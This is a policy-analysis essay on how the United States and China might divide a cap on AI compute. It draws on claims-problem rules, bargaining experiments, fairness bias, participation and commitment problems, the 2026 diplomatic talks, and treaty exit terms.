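Dividing up a total cap is what economists call a claims problem, in which there is too little of something to meet everyone's claims. The usual example is a bankrupt company that owes more than it owns. *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2006) defines three classical rules for such problems and adds an equal split for comparison. Another well-known solution is the contested-garment rule from the Talmud.

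If each state claims what it now holds, the claims are 10 million and 1 million. With a total cap of 4 million, the rules give these limits, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Rule | How it works | Leader | Laggard | Nearest compute formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Each state gets the same percentage of its claim | 3.64 | 0.36 | Fixed ratio of 10 to 1 |
| Constrained equal awards | Each gets the same amount, but never more than its claim | 3 | 1 | Equal ceiling of 3 million with no headroom for the laggard |
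| Constrained equal losses | Each gives up the same amount, but never more than its claim | 4 | 0 | Equal cuts in H100-equivalents |
| Contested garment | Each concedes what it does not claim, and they split the rest | 3.5 | 0.5 | Ratio that changes with the total |
| Equal split | Each gets half, whatever its claim | 2 | 2 | Equal ceiling of 2 million with headroom |

The proportional rule is a freeze scaled down. Each state keeps about 36% of its hardware, and the ratio stays at 10 to 1.

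Constrained equal awards first allots each state 2 million. The laggard claims only 1 million, so the other million goes to the leader. The leader makes all the cuts, and the laggard keeps everything it has but may not build more.

Constrained equal losses is the harshest rule for the laggard. The two states must give up 7 million in total, but the laggard has only 1 million, so it loses everything and the leader gives up the other 6 million. The laggard would keep some hardware only if the total cap were above 9 million, which is the present gap between the two states' holdings.

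In the Talmud's case, two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes the other half and they split the disputed half equally, so the first gets three-quarters and the second gets one-quarter. In the compute example, the laggard claims 1 million of the 4 million cap, so it concedes 3 million. The leader claims more than the whole cap, so it concedes nothing. They split the disputed million equally, so the laggard gets 500,000. It would get the same amount under any total cap between 1 million and 10 million.

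Only the equal split gives the laggard more than it already has. The other rules can leave it room to grow only if it has a larger claim. Suppose each state instead claims what it would have after three years without a deal, 80 million for the leader and 8 million for the laggard, and the total cap is 11 million, their combined holdings today. The proportional rule then gives the leader 10 million and the laggard 1 million, the same as a freeze. Constrained equal awards gives each state 5.5 million, the same as an equal ceiling. The contested-garment rule gives the leader 7 million and the laggard 4 million, and constrained equal losses gives the leader all 11 million.

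So the choice of claims can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the laggard persuaded the leader that the two states had equal claims, all these rules would give them equal limits.

### Whether present holdings are a valid claim

The case for counting present holdings is that companies paid for the chips and built the data centers, and other countries' companies could have done the same. Taking away chips and data centers that companies have already paid for is also more disruptive than refusing permission to build new ones.

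But Chinese companies could not always have done the same, because American export controls stopped them from buying many of the chips they wanted. A state that blocks its rival's purchases cannot easily argue that the rival deserves a low limit because it bought so little. The United States would reply that the controls were a lawful response to a security threat and that it had no duty to supply a rival. That is a good defense of the controls, but it does not show that a permanent limit based on their results would be fair.

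Climate negotiators have argued over similar questions. *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2007) compares several rules for sharing the burden of cutting emissions. One lets countries keep their present shares of total emissions, and another gives every person in the world the same allowance. Two more divide the cost of cuts, one by each country's emissions and the other by the size of its economy.

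For compute, population and economic size could serve as direct bases for dividing a total cap. The next table uses Epoch AI's ratio for present compute and rough figures for the other two:

| Basis | United States to China | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present compute | 7 to 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Economic output at market exchange rates | About 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Equal states | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
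| Population | About 1 to 4 | 20% | 80% |

Dividing compute by population makes sense if compute is mainly a way to provide services to people. It makes much less sense for a limit meant to prevent domination, because it would reverse the imbalance by giving China a four-to-one advantage over the United States.

Economic output is a better compromise. It roughly tracks how much compute a country can pay for and use, and it happens to give a ratio close to 5 to 3. But China's economy is the larger one after adjusting for its lower prices, so the two sides would argue over how to measure output. AI may also add to economic growth, so a state with more compute could raise its own limit by using it.

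Need is the hardest basis to measure. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much compute Chinese developers would need matched its estimate of how much they had. Companies plan around the chips they can get, so their current use mostly reflects what they already have. Measuring need by future plans would avoid that problem, but governments could easily inflate those plans. Need is more useful for setting a minimum, such as enough compute to run hospitals and public services, than for dividing everything above it.

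The climate rule that ties each state's burden to its emissions also has an equivalent for compute. If the state with more AI hardware creates more of the danger, it should bear more of the burden of reducing it. The leader in the example has 91% of the hardware, so it would bear 91% of the burden. This supports proportional cuts if the burden is giving up hardware, but it is also a reason for the leader to pay for most of the inspections.

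### Experiments with claims that cannot all be met

Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, tested whether claims still affect bargaining when the total is too small to meet them. Ninety students in Vienna formed 45 pairs and took a general knowledge quiz. The better performer in each pair earned a claim to 1,660 points, which were worth money, and the other earned a claim to 830. For nearly every pair, a roll of the dice then cut the total from 2,490 points to 2,050. Each pair had 15 minutes to agree on a new division, and if they failed, neither student got any points.

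The quiz winners received 60.5% on average, even though the quiz no longer gave either player any power over the other. Only 11% of the agreements were equal, whereas earlier experiments without claims had almost always produced equal splits. The most common division was about two-thirds to one-third, in proportion to the original claims.

Before bargaining, each student privately said what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Winners said they should get 64.0% on average, and losers largely agreed, saying the winners should get 61.6%. When the shares that two students considered fair for themselves added up to more than the total, the pair took 737 seconds on average to agree, compared with 435 seconds for other pairs.

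Gächter and Riedl used a similar design in their 2006 study but varied how unequal the claims were. They also asked students who were not bargaining what would be fair. The table shows the winner's share under two of the rules, in the outsiders' judgment, and in the actual agreements:

| Claims in points | Proportional | Constrained equal awards | Outsiders' judgment | Actual agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
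| 1,640 and 850 | 65.9% | 58.5% | 65.2% | 57.3% |
| 1,980 and 510 | 79.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% | 58.5% |

When other students ranked the rules by appeal, 27 of 31 put the proportional rule first for the milder claims, and 19 of 29 did so for the more unequal ones. The bargainers settled on much more equal divisions. The study concludes that their agreements came closest to constrained equal awards. That describes the first row well but not the second, where 15 of the 22 agreements were closest to an equal split.

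The second row is more relevant to compute because its claims are almost 4 to 1. It suggests that a much larger claim may bring its holder little more than a moderately larger one. But in both studies, failing to agree left the two bargainers in the same position. A state that leads in compute keeps its chips and can continue building if talks fail, so it would probably concede less than the quiz winners did.

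### Self-serving judgments of fairness

The quiz losers were unusually ready to see the other side's case. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on legal disputes in which researchers randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant before they read about the case. The participants tended to judge fairness in their own side's favor because they evaluated the information selectively, and this bias made negotiations more likely to fail. A field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania also found the bias.

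Babcock and Loewenstein report that reducing the bias also reduces the number of failures to agree. One way to try this is to have people judge what is fair before they know which side they will be on. In their first study, Gächter and Riedl tested this with another 22 pairs, who gave their judgments before taking the quiz. The later winners and losers gave almost identical answers, but five of the 22 pairs still failed to agree, compared with seven of 44 in the main experiment. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the method helped. It would be harder to use with the United States and China, which already know who has more chips.

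The bias may be worse when one side would do better than the other without a deal. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* models this situation and finds that talks break down when the side making the offer does not realize that its own idea of fairness is biased. So a leader could make an offer it considered generous and be surprised when the laggard rejected it.

Governments seem to choose principles in much the same way. In 2004 Lange and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,695 people involved in climate policy, of whom 230 took part. It asked which rule each party would consider most important:

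- For the United States, 52.7% of respondents named the rule based on present emissions, which favors countries that emit a lot.
- For China and the developing countries that negotiated with it, the most common answer, at 37.9%, was an equal allowance per person.

Large majorities of respondents thought self-interest played an important part in these choices, with 93.5% saying so of the United States and 86.1% of the Chinese group. Respondents were less likely to see self-interest in their own side's position. Among those from the European Union, 96.8% saw it behind the Chinese group's position, compared with 75.3% of those from the group itself.

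The survey cannot establish the governments' real motives, because it measured what people thought of each party's position and only 14% of those contacted took part. The answers also did not fit self-interest perfectly, since many respondents expected the European Union to support exemptions for poor countries, which would have raised its own costs.

### Whether fairness is only a cover for power

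A skeptic can conclude from this that fairness arguments only justify what each side wants and has the power to get. American politicians have changed principles as their country's position changed. Senator Jackson's amendment called for equality when the Soviet Union had more missile launchers, while Senator Kyl complained about equal ceilings when the United States had more to cut. Gächter and Riedl also cite an earlier experiment in which players' ideas of fairness closely matched their best strategy.

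The quiz experiments are strong evidence against the complete version of this view. The losers could have blocked any deal and held out for half, but most accepted less. Of the 28 messages in which losers appealed to fairness or entitlement, 13 argued for an unequal division because the other player had done better. People who used fairness only as a tactic would have had no reason to write those 13 messages.

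Lange and colleagues also show how a self-serving argument can change the result. In their model, fairness arguments add to bargaining strength. For two states and one fairness rule, the outcome is the division at which:

α_L / s_L + Λ × (σ_L − s_L) = α_F / s_F + Λ × (σ_F − s_F)

Here α is a state's bargaining strength, s is the share it gets, σ is the share the rule would give it, and Λ is the weight of the argument. Suppose the leader would get 80% of the total cap from bargaining strength alone. If the laggard argues for equal shares and the argument has a weight of 1, equal to the two states' combined bargaining strength, the leader gets about 71%. If the leader replies with an argument of equal weight for shares in proportion to present holdings, it gets 76%. The weights are invented, but the example shows why even an entirely selfish state, facing another, would want a respectable principle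 to cite.

Fairness also narrows the range of likely deals, though not to a single point. Bargainers in the first study could have chosen any division, yet the winner's share had a standard deviation of only 6.7 percentage points. The range narrows much more when bargainers accept a single principle than when two principles compete. In the 2006 study, every agreement between players without claims was an equal split, and introducing claims widened the range.

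Under a total cap of 4 million H100-equivalents, the leader would get 2 million with equal shares and 3.64 million with proportional shares, the two most familiar principles. A deal between these figures would be easier to defend than one that left the laggard with nothing, but the two states could still bargain over the 1.64 million difference. Agreeing early on one basis for the shares would narrow the range further. The laggard might prefer to keep population, economic output and need under discussion, since Schelling's players returned to an equal split when they had too many facts to consider.

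## What each side gains and what it would accept

A state will accept a limit on compute if it expects to do better with the agreement than without one. That choice depends more on the share of compute it expects to hold in later years than on the share it holds today. A state with a tenth of the leader's hardware may welcome a freeze if it thinks it will soon fall further behind, but reject the same freeze if it thinks it is catching up.

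### The participation test

One simple way to compare the formulas is by each state's share of the two states' combined hardware after three years. Limits also bring benefits that both states enjoy, chiefly less danger and less spending on the race. If B is the number of percentage points of share that a state would give up for those benefits, it accepts an agreement when:

share with the deal + B ≥ share without the deal

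The test is crude. It leaves out a state's total compute, and a government that expects a decisive AI system within a year has little reason to care about shares of compute three years from now.

In the invented example, the leader grows from 10 million H100-equivalents to 80 million in three years if there is no deal. A rising laggard expects to narrow the ratio from 10:1 to 3:1, which would give it 26.7 million by then, so its stock must almost triple every year. A falling laggard expects the ratio to widen to 20:1, which would give it only 4 million, or growth of about 1.6-fold a year. The table ranks the formulas for each state by its hardware share, with 1 as the best. It assumes that the laggard builds as fast under each rule as it would have without a deal, until it reaches its limit.

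| Rule | Rising laggard's share | Its rank | Leader's rank | Falling laggard's share | Its rank | Leader's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 10 million | 50% | 1 | 6 | 29% | 3 | 4 |
| Fixed ratio, 5 million to 3 million | 38% | 2 | 5 | 38% | 1 | 6 |
| Convergence on 5 million over five years | 33% | 3 | 4 | 33% | 2 | 5 |
| No deal, training-run cap or capability threshold | 25% | 4 | 3 | 5% | 5= | 1= |
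| Freeze | 9% | 5= | 1= | 9% | 4 | 3 |
| Floating 10 to 1 ratio | 9% | 5= | 1= | 5% | 5= | 1= |

The equal ceiling ranks only third for a laggard that is falling further behind, because the leader keeps all its hardware while the laggard needs five years to reach the ceiling.

Any share one state gains, the other loses, so no rule can give both a larger share than they would have without a deal. They will agree only if they value the limits themselves. Suppose each values them at 10 points of share (B = 10) and so accepts any rule under which it loses less than that. If the laggard is rising, both accept the convergence schedule, under which the leader loses 7.7 points. The leader would reject the 5 to 3 ratio, under which it would lose 12.5 points, and the equal ceiling, under which it would lose 25. The laggard would reject a freeze, under which it would lose 15.9. If the laggard is falling,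 both accept a freeze, under which the leader loses 4.3 points. The leader would reject the rules that narrow the gap further, because it would lose more than 20 points under each.

A floating ratio lets the leader grow, so neither state gets much of the benefit that B measures. Training-run caps and capability thresholds do not change hardware shares and pass the test easily, but the leader would give up some of its lead in models, which this measure does not include.

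The two states may also disagree about the future. If the leader fears that its lead will shrink to 3 to 1 and the laggard fears that the lead will grow to 20 to 1, both prefer a freeze to no deal even when B is zero. If both are optimistic, the leader expects about 95% of the hardware and the laggard expects 25%. Those shares add up to just over 120%, so a deal can suit both only if the limits are worth slightly more than 20 points to the two states together. If the limits were worth 10 points to each, no division would quite suit both.

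Public statements from Washington and Beijing sound like the optimistic case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Asia Times (2026) reports that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, and that more American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Both governments have reason to sound confident before bargaining, so their private forecasts may be gloomier.

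### The commitment problem

A rule that both states accept today may not suit one of them later. As in Powell's account of war, a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave this as one reason states fight even though a bargain would spare them the losses of war.

The convergence schedule shows how this could happen with compute. If the rising laggard refused to sign, it would have 25% of the hardware after three years. Under the schedule, both states have 5 million H100-equivalents five years after signing. If the laggard then left and both returned to their old growth rates, three years later it would have 133 million and the leader 40 million. It could expect 77% of the hardware outside the agreement and only 50% inside, so it would have a strong reason to reopen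 the terms, however sincere its original promise was. A leader that foresees this may reject a schedule that passes the simple test, fearing a demand like the one Japan made for equality in 1934, after twelve years at 60%.

The laggard also has to worry about whether the leader will keep its promises. If it accepts a low limit in return for a supply of chips, it may invest less in its own factories, and the leader could later stop the deliveries or ask for more in return. Recent American policy gives the laggard little reassurance. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the United States dropped the Diffusion Framework, allowed sales of the H200 and then restricted the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

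A freeze causes less of this trouble because the hardware ratio stays the same, an advantage the table does not show. But if the laggard built chip factories during the freeze, it would have a much better alternative to the agreement once they opened, which is another reason to limit new factories.

### American positions

In the Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that put it permanently in second place. This is the central difficulty for Washington, and they conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions, which they call throttling, to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

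In the participation test, such a threat works by lowering the share that the laggard expects without a deal. With B at 10 points, a laggard accepts a freeze only if it would otherwise have 19% or less, a ratio of about 4.2:1 or worse. In theory, a threat that changed its forecast from 3:1 to 5:1 would therefore be enough. But the freeze would still leave it in second place, and if China refuses second place on principle, Washington would have to combine the threat with a limit that becomes more equal over time.

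The side making the threat must also drop it when the other side complies. A laggard that expects the same restrictions whether or not it signs gains nothing by signing. The United States announced its rule on rented compute three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, but did not offer to lift it in exchange for limits on AI.

China can make threats of its own. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit includes a Chinese promise to address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) says fear of trade disruption was already reshaping American chip controls the year before. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that, after the November rule, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington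 pressed ahead. An American trade threat could still get China to negotiate, but the United States would have to be willing to bear some of the economic losses.

Other Americans reject limits altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the harshest case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They expect American courts and agencies to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure China ignores it. They also regard AI as a general-purpose technology that inspectors can't count as they count weapons, since the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud access for as long as it can.

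Unequal compliance is a serious worry and a good reason to refuse any limit that depends on each government policing itself. The claim that nobody can inspect compute is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg want controls to cover chips "already in the wild". Officials would have to track chips to apply such controls, and tracking chips is also most of what inspectors would have to do under a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg concede that enforcement of export controls is currently leaky, so the policy they prefer also has a verification problem.

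They also cite estimates that American control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, though they say an AI model largely wrote that part of the article. If those estimates are right, Washington's bargaining power will decline, and a US government that wants a deal would get better terms by seeking one early.

The R Street Institute favors talking to China without signing an agreement. Besides the Washington Naval Treaty, it cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. The convention has no inspection system, so the case is strong evidence against unverified limits but much weaker evidence against verified ones. R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. It is right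 about parameters, but a stock cap would count chips, whose computing power is a reasonable equivalent of tonnage.

R Street would accept a crisis channel, discussion of shared concerns and some consensus on military AI. The Trump administration's policy has ended up close to that list. Trump said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent calls the American technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A government with these views would reject almost any formula that narrows its lead, and might accept a freeze only if it expected that lead to shrink without one.

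### Chinese positions

Beijing has said much less about what it wants. In a commentary on the renewed dialogue, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy observes that the United States is left to shape many of the proposed agenda items because China has no clear public agenda (Tsinghua CISS).

The official language on equality is general. Chinese readouts of the November meeting said both leaders agreed that relations should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and the White House used almost the same words in May. The phrase refers to the whole relationship, not to AI specifically. A Chinese negotiator could cite fairness to support an equal ceiling, and an American one could cite reciprocity to support equal percentage cuts.

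Chinese officials often bring up development when they discuss AI risks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying in May that the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together to promote both the development and the governance of AI. Xi has emphasized control, calling in November for more coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A cap on the largest training runs would fit both aims better than a freeze, because Chinese companies could keep adding hardware to serve their customers.

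China's most specific complaints are about export controls. Its foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the negative factors it had introduced. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judges in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wants to prevent new tariffs and export controls. A promise of no further controls would therefore have some value to China even before the two sides discussed a cap.

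Some Chinese experts also distrust the Cold War model. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist who met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one anonymous remark, but it suggests that SALT may be a less persuasive precedent for Chinese negotiators than for American ones.

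Goldstein and Salib are probably right that China would refuse permanent second place, although none of these statements directly confirms it. A government that objects this strongly to limits on its purchases is unlikely to sign a treaty that makes them permanent. Nothing in the public record settles whether China would accept second place for two or three years.

### The talks of 2026

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their teams met in Geneva in May 2024, according to a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai (Fudan CGAIG). In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

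Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterward that they had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House fact sheet covered 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year and new boards for trade and investment, but did not mention AI.

In the days before the September summit in Washington, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the AI dialogue within the existing trade talks and held a first session on risks and benefits, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold another session by the end of November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what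 each side would have to tell the other. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The two governments published different names for the dialogue. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text used "artificial intelligence", and the foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to ET Net, a Hong Kong news agency. The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but a compute limit would need a single text with one definition of a chip and one way of counting.

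Early in November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI. Shared testing methods would be a first step towards a capability threshold, though neither government has described them that way.

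Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips. The dispute over chips remains open, along with others that a trade truce contains until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

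The outcomes the two governments have announced do not limit chips, training runs or AI capabilities, and they include no inspections. The understanding on military decisions comes closest to a limit, but it governs how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to build as much as they like. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". So far the two governments have agreed only on measures that require neither to give up any share of compute. Based on the participation test, one would expect them to start with such measures.

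### What could make an unwelcome limit acceptable

A side payment can turn a formula that one state would reject into one that both prefer to no deal. The freeze that the rising laggard refuses is an example. If the leader stays at 10 million H100-equivalents and each state again values the limits at 10 points, the laggard needs at least 15% of the combined hardware, or about 1.8 million, which is 0.8 million more than it has. The leader would accept any deal that leaves it with at least 65%, which allows the laggard up to 5.4 million. Both would accept a limit for the laggard anywhere in that range, provided it can get the chips.

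Chip sales are the most obvious thing the leader could offer in return for a limit, because it makes the chips and the laggard's companies want them. Washington already uses permission to sell chips as a bargaining tool. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD won permission to sell certain AI chips to China in return for giving 15% of the revenue to the US Treasury, and by December the administration had approved the more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Each sale that Washington approves for revenue is one it can no longer offer in return for a limit. Trump said that November that he might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, and he could have made that offer conditional on an AI agreement.

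Chips offered as compensation may appeal more to Chinese companies than to the Chinese government. Phillips-Robins and Tan mention reported orders for more than 2 million H200s, but Beijing restricts imports to protect its own chipmakers. Beijing might value access to chipmaking equipment more, though the leader would be much more reluctant to sell that.

The leader could instead share its finished models, as Plan A proposes, or rent out computing time. That would give the laggard many of the benefits of AI without moving any hardware, and the leader could cut off access if it caught the laggard cheating. But the laggard would depend on its rival's goodwill, and American controls have already led Chinese companies to avoid that kind of dependence. The laggard could also use shared models to train its own. Dodge and Hochberg complain that Chinese developers do this with American models and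 then release the results openly, which undercuts American companies.

Because of the commitment problem, the choice between these forms of compensation determines which side bears the risk of a breach. The leader bears it if it delivers chips, which it can't take back, while the laggard bears it if the leader only provides access that it can withdraw. Negotiators could split the risk by having the leader deliver some chips at each inspection and provide the rest of the promised computing power as rented time until later deliveries replaced it.

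### Expiry dates and the right to leave

A time limit can make an unequal rule easier to accept without any payment. In the example, the rising laggard loses 3.9 points of share after one year of a freeze, 9.2 after two and 15.9 after three. If it values the limits at 10 points, it would accept a two-year freeze and refuse a three-year one. A shorter freeze reduces the danger less, so B would probably be smaller, but the laggard's loss still grows quickly with the length of the freeze.

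Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the most detailed advice on how such an agreement should end. The paper assumes a cap on training compute like the one in MIRI's draft, with the NATO states and China as members. It recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If the members could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the cap by two years or let it lapse. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

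The notice period is there in case a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so four months' notice would let a member respond before the outsider was ready. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

Earlier treaties differ widely in how they let members leave:

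| Treaty | Term | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years at least | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| START | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | Later treaties replaced it |
| New START | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Extended once; Russia suspended participation; now expired |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | No member has withdrawn |
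| Paris Agreement on climate change | Unlimited; no exit in the first 3 years | 1 year | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

Finke found that none of the surveyed treaties sets conditions for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Most specify only how a dissatisfied member may leave. A compute agreement that relaxed as AI became safer would therefore need terms that these treaties lack.

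A right to leave makes signing less risky, especially for a state that doubts its own forecast. It can also make secret cheating less attractive, because a dissatisfied state has a legal way out. If the state leaves legally, the other side learns of the breakout at the start, and the four-month notice period is twice the restart time in the slower of Gan's cases. The notice period protects the laggard less well. The laggard could hardly finish a new data center in four months even if it had the chips, while the leader could use its existing hardware as soon as the limits ended.

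Five years seems too long for most of the hardware formulas. A lagging state that is catching up would refuse even a much shorter freeze, and under any cap, better algorithms would let states do many times more with the same compute by the end of the term. Five years suits a cap on training runs better, but Finke warns that developers who expect the cap to lapse would spend the last part of the term preparing for that. Unless their hardware stock was also capped, they would have five years of accumulated hardware ready for much larger runs on the day the training cap expired.

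The rule for extensions also affects bargaining power. Under Finke's proposal, the members must agree to an extension, so a state that expects to gain from unrestricted growth can let the agreement lapse or demand better terms for renewing it. An automatic extension would favor the state that gains from the existing limits. Under a freeze, it would also make the laggard's second place look permanent again, so the laggard would have good reason to insist on a firm end date or a later step to more equal limits.
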